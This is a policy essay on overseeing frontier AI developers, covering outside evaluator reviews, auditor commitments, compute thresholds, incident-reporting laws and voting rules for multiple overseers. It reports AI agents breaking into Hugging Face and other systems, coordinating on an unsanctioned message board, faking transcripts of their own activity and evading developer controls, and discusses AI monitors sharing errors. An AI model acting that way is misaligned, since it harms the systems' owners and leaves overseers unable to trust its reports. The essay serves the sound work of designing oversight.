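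Suppose the government instead pays a fee of 30 and takes it back whenever it discovers a missed violation. A careful regulator earns 20. If the government discovers half of all missed violations, a careless regulator earns 18, so being careful pays slightly better. If the government discovers only a quarter, a careless regulator earns 24, so regulators become careless again.

The government has to discover at least 42 per cent of missed violations if the fee is 30, but only 12.5 per cent if the fee is 100. A government with few experts can therefore partly make up for this by paying more, as long as it rechecks some of the work. Higher fees don't help if officials are dishonest, because an official could overlook a real missed violation or invent one to punish a regulator.

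### Outside reviews of AI companies in 2026

AI companies already let some outsiders examine them, on terms the companies have largely been free to accept or refuse. The best-documented examples come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims about safety. Early in 2026 it ran a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

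In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an explanation of the differences.

METR's October review covered another part of a later Anthropic report, on the risk that models might pursue harmful aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but redacted nothing. During the company's review, METR altered some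 wording and improved part of its method after receiving comments, but changed none of its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

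Anthropic did not veto this criticism, which is some evidence that an evaluator can be critical even when the developer holds a veto. But Anthropic had chosen to take part, and a mandate has to work for companies that would rather not. Outsiders also can't tell whether the veto made the reviewers more cautious in their first draft. An evaluator that wants to be invited back depends on the developer's goodwill, whether or not the developer pays it.

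In November, METR published work based on much greater access, including a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers.

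Greater access therefore gave METR a better-informed view but left the public less able to check it. This did less harm than it might have because METR could freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who disagree with METR's interpretation cannot test it.

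### Who chooses the records

An evaluator may also depend on the developer to decide which records are relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts the search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

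Preparing for an outside review uncovered something the company's own search had missed. This case also shows why an evaluator should be able to draw its own sample, since an honest developer can leave out important records without knowing it.

Evaluators can create risks too. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Mandating more tests of dangerous capabilities without rules for running them safely could cause some of the harm the tests are meant to prevent.

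Accident investigators also depend on company records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, which it described as brief, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, later discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee. The written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. But the agents were OpenAI's, and an outside investigator who cannot demand the company's logs, or interview its staff without permission, learns only what the company is willing to provide. Such investigators can establish what the agents did in the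 records they examined, but they are much less able to rule out similar incidents elsewhere in the company.

### The December deadline for hiring auditors

Hashim and colleagues reported that, at the start of December 2026, AI developers agreed with the White House task force on AI to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other commitments. By 31 December, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

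The promises are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeats Semafor's description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding". Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The listed commitments also don't cover how the companies should choose or pay their auditors, what the auditors may see, or whether anyone will publish the results.

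A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm on 30 December. The agreement can still be useful, since a conscientious company can hire a demanding auditor and learn from it. But the arrangement has the main weakness of Gujarat's old system and lacks its legal duty to submit a report. Congress could add that duty. Two of the pending federal bills rely on independent verification organisations, while a third would place government evaluators inside the companies.

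### Five choices for a drafter

The drafters of a mandate should first decide **who assigns the evaluator**, because a developer that can choose or dismiss its evaluator can get around most later safeguards. A public lottery among qualified evaluators takes the choice away from developers without giving it to an official, and even an official who knows little about AI can run one. The law should require published conditions for joining the list of evaluators and exclude anyone who has recently worked for the developer, since a self-serving official could otherwise fill the list with friends. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which is surely true of a frontier developer. Until there are enough qualified evaluators for a meaningful lottery, a public testing institute could join the list or do the evaluations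 itself.

Developers can still bear the cost of evaluations if they pay a levy into a common fund, which pays evaluators a fee set in advance. The fee has to cover proper testing, as it did in Gujarat's new system. A formula in the statute, based on the amount of testing required, would stop an official from underfunding the system or rewarding a favoured evaluator. Bonuses for accuracy suit tests that another team can repeat. For matters of judgement, Bova and colleagues' approach seems safer. Under it, evaluators lose part of their fee only when a second team, given the same evidence, finds a serious problem that the first team had no good reason to miss. The law should also stop evaluators from selling the developer other services, because the developer could use those contracts to reward them.

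The law must also specify **what the evaluator can see**. Access should cover at least the model with and without its safeguards, internal safety reports, and records of how staff use the model before release. The evaluator should draw its own sample of records and be able to interview staff without managers present. This much access creates a risk of leaks, which grows with the number of evaluators. Evaluators could do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, using computers that cannot send data out. They should have to prove that a test environment is isolated before running a dangerous test in it.

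**Who rechecks the evaluator** is the choice that most depends on government, because even private regulators need someone to discover what they missed. The evaluator should have no say in who rechecks its work, and the rechecking team should never compete for the same evaluation work. Gujarat's 20 per cent recheck rate may be too low for AI. At that rate, an evaluator that does three evaluations a year has about an even chance of avoiding a recheck all year. Rechecking half of all evaluations would reduce that chance to one in eight. With perhaps 18 frontier models a year, this would mean nine rechecks, fewer than the 12 full reviews that the understaffed licensing office in the earlier example could manage. The evaluations to recheck should be drawn by lot, except that any evaluation that clears an open-weight model should be rechecked automatically.

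Finally, the law must specify **who sees the results**. If only one agency receives the report, its officials may not understand it, or can bury it to protect themselves. The full report should also go to a second public body that answers to different people. The public should get the conclusions, the reasons for them, and a description of what the developer redacted and how much it mattered, as METR's recent agreements allow. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and ask a court to protect a genuine trade secret, but not veto the report. The public version should come out on a fixed date even if the agency has done nothing.

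## Compute reporting and incident reporting

Reporting duties require less of a government than audits or licences do. A developer tells the state that it is training a large model, or that something has gone wrong, and carries on without waiting for an answer. A bad official can probably do only limited damage under such a duty, because an official who only receives reports cannot stop a model, and a report that is ignored stays on file for an honest successor or a court. In the worked example, reporting under a self-serving overseer was only 1 per cent worse than no regime.

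A reporting duty can turn into a licence, however, if the law makes sales depend on it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data sources, safety tests and known risks, without having to meet any standard. But business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. A competent official could use this "off-switch" to contain a danger that only one developer had noticed, but a self-serving one could use it against a favoured company's rival. A drafter who wants reporting to stay harmless even under bad officials should put any power to suspend a model in a separate provision, with its own grounds and appeal.

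### How a compute threshold works

Governments need some way to decide which models to ask about before anyone has tested them. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is convenient because developers can estimate it in advance and because models trained with more of it are generally more capable. For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

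Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the two resulting models would be almost identical. Either run would take about a month on ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

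Applying a compute threshold takes little expertise, and because the threshold is the same for every developer, it leaves officials little room for favours. Checking a developer's figure is harder. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that a data centre training a language model looks much like one used for advertising or weather forecasting, and gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented chips. Trained on 15 trillion tokens, that model would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the EU's threshold anyway. Cloud providers may notice much larger runs, as Carpenter and Ezell suggested, but they would not see runs in a developer's own data centre.

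### The 2023 order and the EU's presumption

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at 40 per cent of that speed could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about 29 days.

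The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025, so the duty to file reports ended when the president who imposed it left office. Any reports already filed could outlast the officials who received them. A statutory duty is harder to end, though a legislature can still cut funding for the staff who read the reports.

The compute threshold from Biden's order survived in state legislation. CSIS traces the thresholds in US state bills to the order, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law uses this number only to help determine which developers have duties. It does not require a company to tell the state when it starts a large training run.

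The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the Act's strictest duties for models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

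### Why thresholds go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The state laws would not cover the new model, though it would be just as dangerous. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal think tank LawAI expects models below 10²⁶ to overtake today's most capable models soon. Public data do not show whether the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was above the 10²⁶ threshold.

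Training compute also excludes the computation used to run the model after training. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. If a million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model each produced 50 tokens a second, in 12 days they would perform as many operations as the training run required. A developer can make a model more capable by having it reason for longer, or by having many copies work together, without adding to the training total.

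Someone therefore has to update the threshold. The Commission can change the EU's number and designate individual models below it. New York's law lets officials write rules. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of California's law would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by rule. The final version provides for regular recommendations on the definitions but leaves the decision to the legislature.

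The threshold slowly becomes useless if nobody uses the power to update it. A self-serving official could set it just above a favoured company's models or designate only that company's rivals. Such favouritism matters little when the only consequence is a report, but the EU's threshold also triggers duties to assess and reduce risks, so it could burden a rival much more there.

LawAI suggests attaching the reporting duty to developers instead of models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, it would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including unfinished ones. Officials would have fewer decisions to make, and a covered company could not avoid reporting by using a smaller model. The rule would not cover a new company whose models all stayed below the threshold, so the threshold would still need updating.

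### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting is required after something has happened, and the main laws differ in how soon a company must report it and what the company risks by failing to report it.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
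| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" in one of four categories | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State authorities | $3 million for a repeat violation |

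California passed its law in 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

California's four categories of reportable incidents are narrow. As LawAI explains, a developer must report stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. The third category covers catastrophes, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only where this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgment first.

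The EU's definition has a different flaw, which is that its drafters wrote it for finished AI products and never adapted it when they added rules for the underlying models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital attack might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, both include serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this broader reading persuasive, but neither document binds a court.

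### What companies reported in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI told the public and the EU AI Office, but it did not have to report the attack to California, its home state. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Some of the agents had faked the transcripts of their own activity, but nobody was hurt.

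The EU may not have been able to require a report either. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, including the unreleased model's part. If all the agents had been running on internal models, it would have been much less clear that OpenAI had a duty to report.

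In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about this incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The unclear definition may explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, but it meant that the AI Office heard about the most famous incident and not about an earlier warning.

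California's definition of a reportable incident was once broader. The State Assembly's analysis of late amendments to SB 53 lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The Assembly's analysis does not name who asked for this change, so the evidence of capture is circumstantial. This is still the closest thing to a documented case of industry pressure keeping an AI overseer from learning about a real event.

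OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it by requiring tighter cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might partly be a way to hold back competitors, who would find the costs harder to absorb. That would fit the prediction that companies stop opposing a rule once they have paid to comply with it. But OpenAI had also just suffered a very public failure, and wanting to look responsible could by itself explain the request.

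Governor Gavin Newsom has since moved to widen the reporting duty. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to recommend a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), their recommendations, published in November, include expanded reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If California adopts both, a report could lead directly to a shutdown order, so the drafter should test the two together.

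### Reports that tell officials too little

Under SB 53, a developer that reports an incident has to state only when it happened, why it meets the legal definition and whether it was connected with the company's own use of a model, and to add a "short and plain" account of events. The law does not let the emergency office demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. An official who knows little about AI could not tell from such a report whether the developer had fixed the cause, and an expert might not be able to either. A later official who read the report would have the same problem, so keeping reports on file helps only if they contain enough detail.

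More detailed incident reports take more staff to review. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will determine how well the law works. If six developers each filed 80 detailed reports a year and an analyst spent two days on each report, four or five analysts could handle them. If the state also required reports of near misses and the total rose tenfold, it would need about 44 analysts, more than the EU AI Office has in its evaluation unit. A small office would do better to take brief reports of near misses and ask for details on a few, choosing some at random so that officials cannot simply skip a friend's reports.

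### Companies that decide what to notice

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developer chooses which assessments to do, so it can tell the state less by looking less carefully. An honest company can miss things too, as Anthropic did when it overlooked one of the four intrusions in its first search of its test records.

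The penalties do little to counter this. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion sees a 10 per cent chance of getting caught if it hides an incident. Under California's maximum fine for one violation, its expected cost is $100,000, which is trivial beside the cost of pausing a training run. Under the EU's maximum, the expected cost is $60 million, but it is unclear whether the AI Office would impose such a fine over a disputed definition.

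LawAI proposes that developers report a list of events they can observe without judging how dangerous they are. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not any harm follows. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. This design suits weak overseers because an official who knows little about AI can still ask whether a model broke into someone else's computer, and a self-serving official would find it hard to deny that it did.

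### Confidential reports as leverage

More informative reports are also more useful to a dishonest official. The spying and retaliation that Mehta warns of could happen under any regime that collects sensitive information. If misuse of this information did as much harm as the abuse of licences in the worked example, A would rise from 0.3 to 2, and the loss from reporting under a self-serving overseer would be 6.75 per model, compared with 5.0 under no regime. Reporting therefore degrades gracefully only if the law limits what officials can do with what they learn.

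LawAI proposes letting California's emergency office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings, and requiring developers to keep evidence for five years. These powers would make reports that lack detail much less of a problem. They would also let an official investigate a disfavoured company whenever it reported a near miss. A drafter could reduce this risk by limiting the investigation to the reported incident and letting the company challenge demands that go beyond it.

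Companies may also fear that what they disclose will be used against them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has decided the case, but other developers can already see that a number OpenAI allegedly gave investigators is being used against it.

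Aviation offers a partial answer. In the US, pilots and others can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI, or a weaker promise that the EU AI Office will treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. The protection should cover reporting but not the conduct reported, so that a reckless developer can't escape penalties just by filing a report.

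### Chips that nobody can count

Another weakness of compute reporting is that officials may not know where the chips are or who is using them. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. These were allegations, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that anyone had diverted its chips.

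The dispute illustrates the limits of sales records. A sales record identifies the buyer, but officials need an inspection to confirm that the chips are still in the buyer's data centre, and customer records to learn who rents time on them from abroad. A developer can also split a training run between several rented clusters, each below a reporting threshold. Requiring both the developer and the cloud provider to report would help, since officials could compare the two accounts, but it would not reveal a developer that uses its own undeclared chips.

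### Inspections and alarms

An overseer can look for unreported problems or wait for someone to complain. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this choice in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a study of how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress on its own initiative examines a sample of an agency's work. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal procedures to raise the alarm when an agency does something wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols waste time on conduct that nobody objects to and still miss many violations that people do object to.

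California's dealings with OpenAI followed the alarm pattern. After the break-in became public, the attorney general issued the subpoena covered in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Fifteen states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

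Alarms suit an overseer with little money or expertise. They also make it harder for a dishonest official to ignore a problem, because the person who complained knows about it. But they work only if someone notices the problem and has a reason to report it. Hugging Face could tell that somebody had attacked it, but if a model deceives its developer during an internal test, no outsider is hurt and only employees know.

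Routine inspection can find incidents that employees don't report. If a developer has 1,000 test records and ten contain unreported incidents, an inspector who draws 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. Drawing 200 raises the chance to about 89 per cent. A lottery should decide which companies and records are inspected, because a self-serving inspector could otherwise choose whom to inspect. An ignorant inspector might still not recognise an incident in the records drawn. Tips from employees direct inspectors to problems that a random sample would probably miss.

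Employees need protection to raise an alarm. California and Illinois forbid retaliation, and require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. California's protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not qualify. A drafter should extend the protections to all staff and contractors, and to honest reports of events that turn out not to meet the legal definition. Otherwise employees would have to interpret the same unclear terms that companies have struggled with.

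Employees should also be able to choose which of at least two public bodies to report to, because an official who is friendly with the developer could bury a complaint or reveal who made it. Companies' reports should likewise go to more than one recipient. Under SB 53, the emergency office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government, the state's political leaders and some state agencies, but do not have to. They can't warn other developers with the same weakness, and the public gets only combined figures once a year. LawAI proposes allowing confidential alerts to those developers and quicker publication of anonymised findings.

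As with evaluators' reports, the law should require every incident report to go automatically to a second office and set a date for the public summary, so that sharing doesn't depend on an official's decision. One body could keep the most sensitive technical details, while the others received enough to know what had happened and whom to ask. If the summary didn't appear on time, journalists and legislators would notice, even without knowing what was in the reports.

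## How many overseers must agree

Sending a report to a second office makes it harder to suppress, because one honest recipient is enough to publish it. Sharing a decision about whether to release a model is harder. If three overseers review a model and disagree, the law has to specify what happens next, and a rule that makes wrongful approvals rarer can make wrongful refusals more common, or the reverse.

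### Combining fallible judgments

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985), which the *American Economic Review* published in 1986, is the standard analysis. It models evaluators who all want the right outcome but sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. They had economies in mind. An inventor whom one firm turns down can try another, but if a country's only planning bureau rejects an idea, nobody uses it.

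A polyarchy is narrower than a polycentric design, whose members might each hold a veto.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. Let m be the chance that one overseer approves a dangerous model and b the chance that one overseer blocks a safe one, and suppose that n overseers make their mistakes independently. If any one of them can block a release, a dangerous model gets out only when all n approve it. A safe model gets out only when nobody blocks it, which has a chance of (1 − b)ⁿ. Therefore

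wrongful release = mⁿ and wrongful block = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If any one of them can approve a release, the two errors swap places. A dangerous model stays in only when all n block it, and a safe model stays in only when all n make the same mistake:

wrongful release = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ and wrongful block = bⁿ

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to committees in which k of the n members must approve. When two of three must approve, a dangerous model is released if exactly two overseers approve it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. With m at 0.3, the chance of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The table uses m = 0.3 and b = 0.2.

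| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Three overseers, any one can block | 0.027 | 0.488 |
| Three overseers, two must approve | 0.216 | 0.104 |
| Three overseers, any one can approve | 0.657 | 0.008 |

Giving all three a veto nearly eliminates wrongful releases but stops almost half of the safe models. Only the majority rule improves on a single overseer in both columns.

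### What to do with a split vote

When all three overseers agree, every rule gives the same result. Sah and Stiglitz observed, for two evaluators, that the choice of rule therefore depends only on whether the average project with mixed reviews is worth accepting.

In the earlier worked example, 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. About 9 of the dangerous models and 365 of the safe ones will get two approvals and one objection. If the loss is 100 for each dangerous release and 4 for each delay of a safe model, releasing all the models with split votes leads to a total loss of about 945, and blocking them all leads to a loss of about 1,459, so two approvals should be enough. If the loss for each dangerous release is 1,000, the total loss from releasing them rises to about 9,450, and a single objection should stop a model.

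In this example, one approval is enough if releasing a dangerous model is less than about 4 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Two approvals are best if it is between about 4 and 39 times as bad, and above that all three overseers should have to approve.

As Sah and Stiglitz found more generally, the required number of approvals should rise as the mix of projects gets worse. It should also rise with the size of the committee, but more slowly than the committee grows. With five overseers and the original stakes, the best rule requires three approvals, and the average loss per model is 1.04, compared with 2.26 for one overseer alone. If each overseer has a veto, the loss is 2.57. A legislature that keeps adding agencies with vetoes can therefore do worse than it would with a single fallible official, even when all the officials are honest.

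The overseers should also review each model at the same time. If three overseers with vetoes review in sequence and each review takes a month, a safe model that passes them all waits two extra months. On the earlier assumption that three months' delay causes a loss of 4, this wait causes a loss of about 2.7, which is more than the extra overseers save. Reviewing in sequence does save some work, because a model that one overseer blocks never reaches the next. Each model would need about 2.4 reviews on average instead of 3.

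### When one overseer is corrupt

Suppose a developer has captured one of the three overseers, who now approves every model it submits. Or suppose instead that one overseer has a grudge against the developer and blocks every model. In either case, the other two are honest and make mistakes at the same rates as before.

| Rule | Wrongful release if one always approves | Wrongful block if one always blocks |
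|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Two must approve | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Any one can approve | 1.0 | 0.04 |

If one of the three overseers is captured, a veto rule still lets the two honest ones stop 91 per cent of dangerous models, but it also lets one hostile official block every release. Under majority rule, no member can approve or block a model alone. However, a captured member needs only one of the other two to make a mistake, so the panel releases 51 per cent of dangerous models, more than one honest overseer would.

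A corrupt official is more likely to sell individual decisions than to vote the same way every time. Buyers should pay less for a vote that changes fewer outcomes, and a lone official's vote always determines the outcome. When any of three members can block a release, a corrupt member's objection will, 64 per cent of the time, stop a rival's safe model that would otherwise have passed, but the member's approval gets a friend's dangerous model released only 9 per cent of the time. Under the majority rule, the figures are 32 and 42 per cent.

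Dividing oversight can also make bribes harder to arrange. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models self-interested regulators who may collude with the firm they regulate. In the model, splitting tasks and monitoring among several regulators can reduce each one's discretion to do harm and make it easier to design rules that make collusion unprofitable.

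Their model concerns a firm with private information, but a simpler, invented example shows one way this can happen. A developer would lose 30 if a danger in its model came to light. A lone official who finds the danger can demand almost 30 to stay silent, so the government would have to offer a reward of about 30 to get a report. If two officials find the danger and either can expose it, the developer has to bribe both. It would pay at most 30 in total, so at least one official would get 15 or less, and a reward slightly above 15 would be enough to tempt that official to report.

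The advantage depends on the voting rule. If one approval is enough for release, the developer only needs to bribe the cheaper official. The advantage also disappears if the officials can make a binding deal with each other and share the bribe. Laffont and Martimort's result assumes that the regulators make only corrupt offers that the firm will accept whatever its private circumstances. Separation can have a drawback even when it works. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that a firm with two regulators profits less from its private information than a firm with one, but resources are also allocated less efficiently.

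### When overseers make the same mistake

The case for duplication in government has often relied on an analogy with engineering. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article on overlapping agencies with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely using other features of the plane, because an airliner has more than one way to do most essential jobs. Landau argued, in a passage quoted by Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" could bring "geometric increases in reliability".

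Under the formula mⁿ, each added veto cuts wrongful releases by 70 per cent, much as each backup rudder control makes failure rarer. But a backup rudder control has one main way to fail, whereas an overseer can wrongly approve or wrongly block, and adding vetoes makes only wrongful approvals rarer.

The analogy also depends on the parts failing independently. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, and in 1989 the breakup of one engine disabled all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) uses the DC-10's hydraulics to show that redundant parts are rarely independent.

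Suppose that three overseers with vetoes reach one shared judgment half of the time and judge independently otherwise. The chance of a wrongful release is then

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.16

which is six times the earlier figure of 0.027. Adding more overseers hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would release 15 per cent of dangerous models. Wrongful blocks become less common, falling from 0.488 to 0.344, because the overseers now share their false alarms too. If a dangerous release costs 1,000, the average loss per model triples, from 3.2 to 9.5.

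AI overseers are likely to make the same mistakes because so much of their evidence comes from the developer. Three agencies that relied on Anthropic's first search of its test records would all have missed the same intrusion. Agencies that use the same standard tests will overlook the same dangers, and they may all misjudge a model that behaves better during tests.

One person, such as a president, may also appoint all three overseers, and a bad president may choose three bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized.

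Overseers can also make the same mistakes because of the software they use. No team of people can read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched, so overseers will have to leave much of the reading to AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and warned that this could weaken panels of AI judges. As models improve, an overseer might trust its AI checkers more, even though adding a second checker becomes less useful.

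Using models from different developers makes overseers somewhat less likely to share errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how 15 open-weight models from five families judged the same claims. One method used probes, which read a model's judgment from its internal state instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checkers each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models, 9 per cent would get past both if their errors were independent, about 17 per cent at a correlation of 0.36 and about 14 per cent at 0.26. According to the study, errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, which is closer to what an overseer does.

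If three overseers all read the same company report, giving them different evidence would probably help more than adding a fourth. One could build its own tests, another could draw its own sample of company records, and the third could interview staff. Each would then see less and might miss more dangerous models. But if each missed 40 per cent of them, independently of the others, only about 6 per cent would get past all three.

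### When overseers leave the work to each other

Overseers may also behave differently when they know someone else is checking. Sah and Stiglitz showed that it can be sensible for an evaluator to apply a lower standard when a colleague will recheck any approval than when the approval is final. Suppose three overseers with vetoes become more lenient, so that each approves half of the dangerous models but blocks only 5 per cent of the safe ones. At the original stakes, the average loss falls from 1.99 to 1.17, because the panel stops far fewer safe models.

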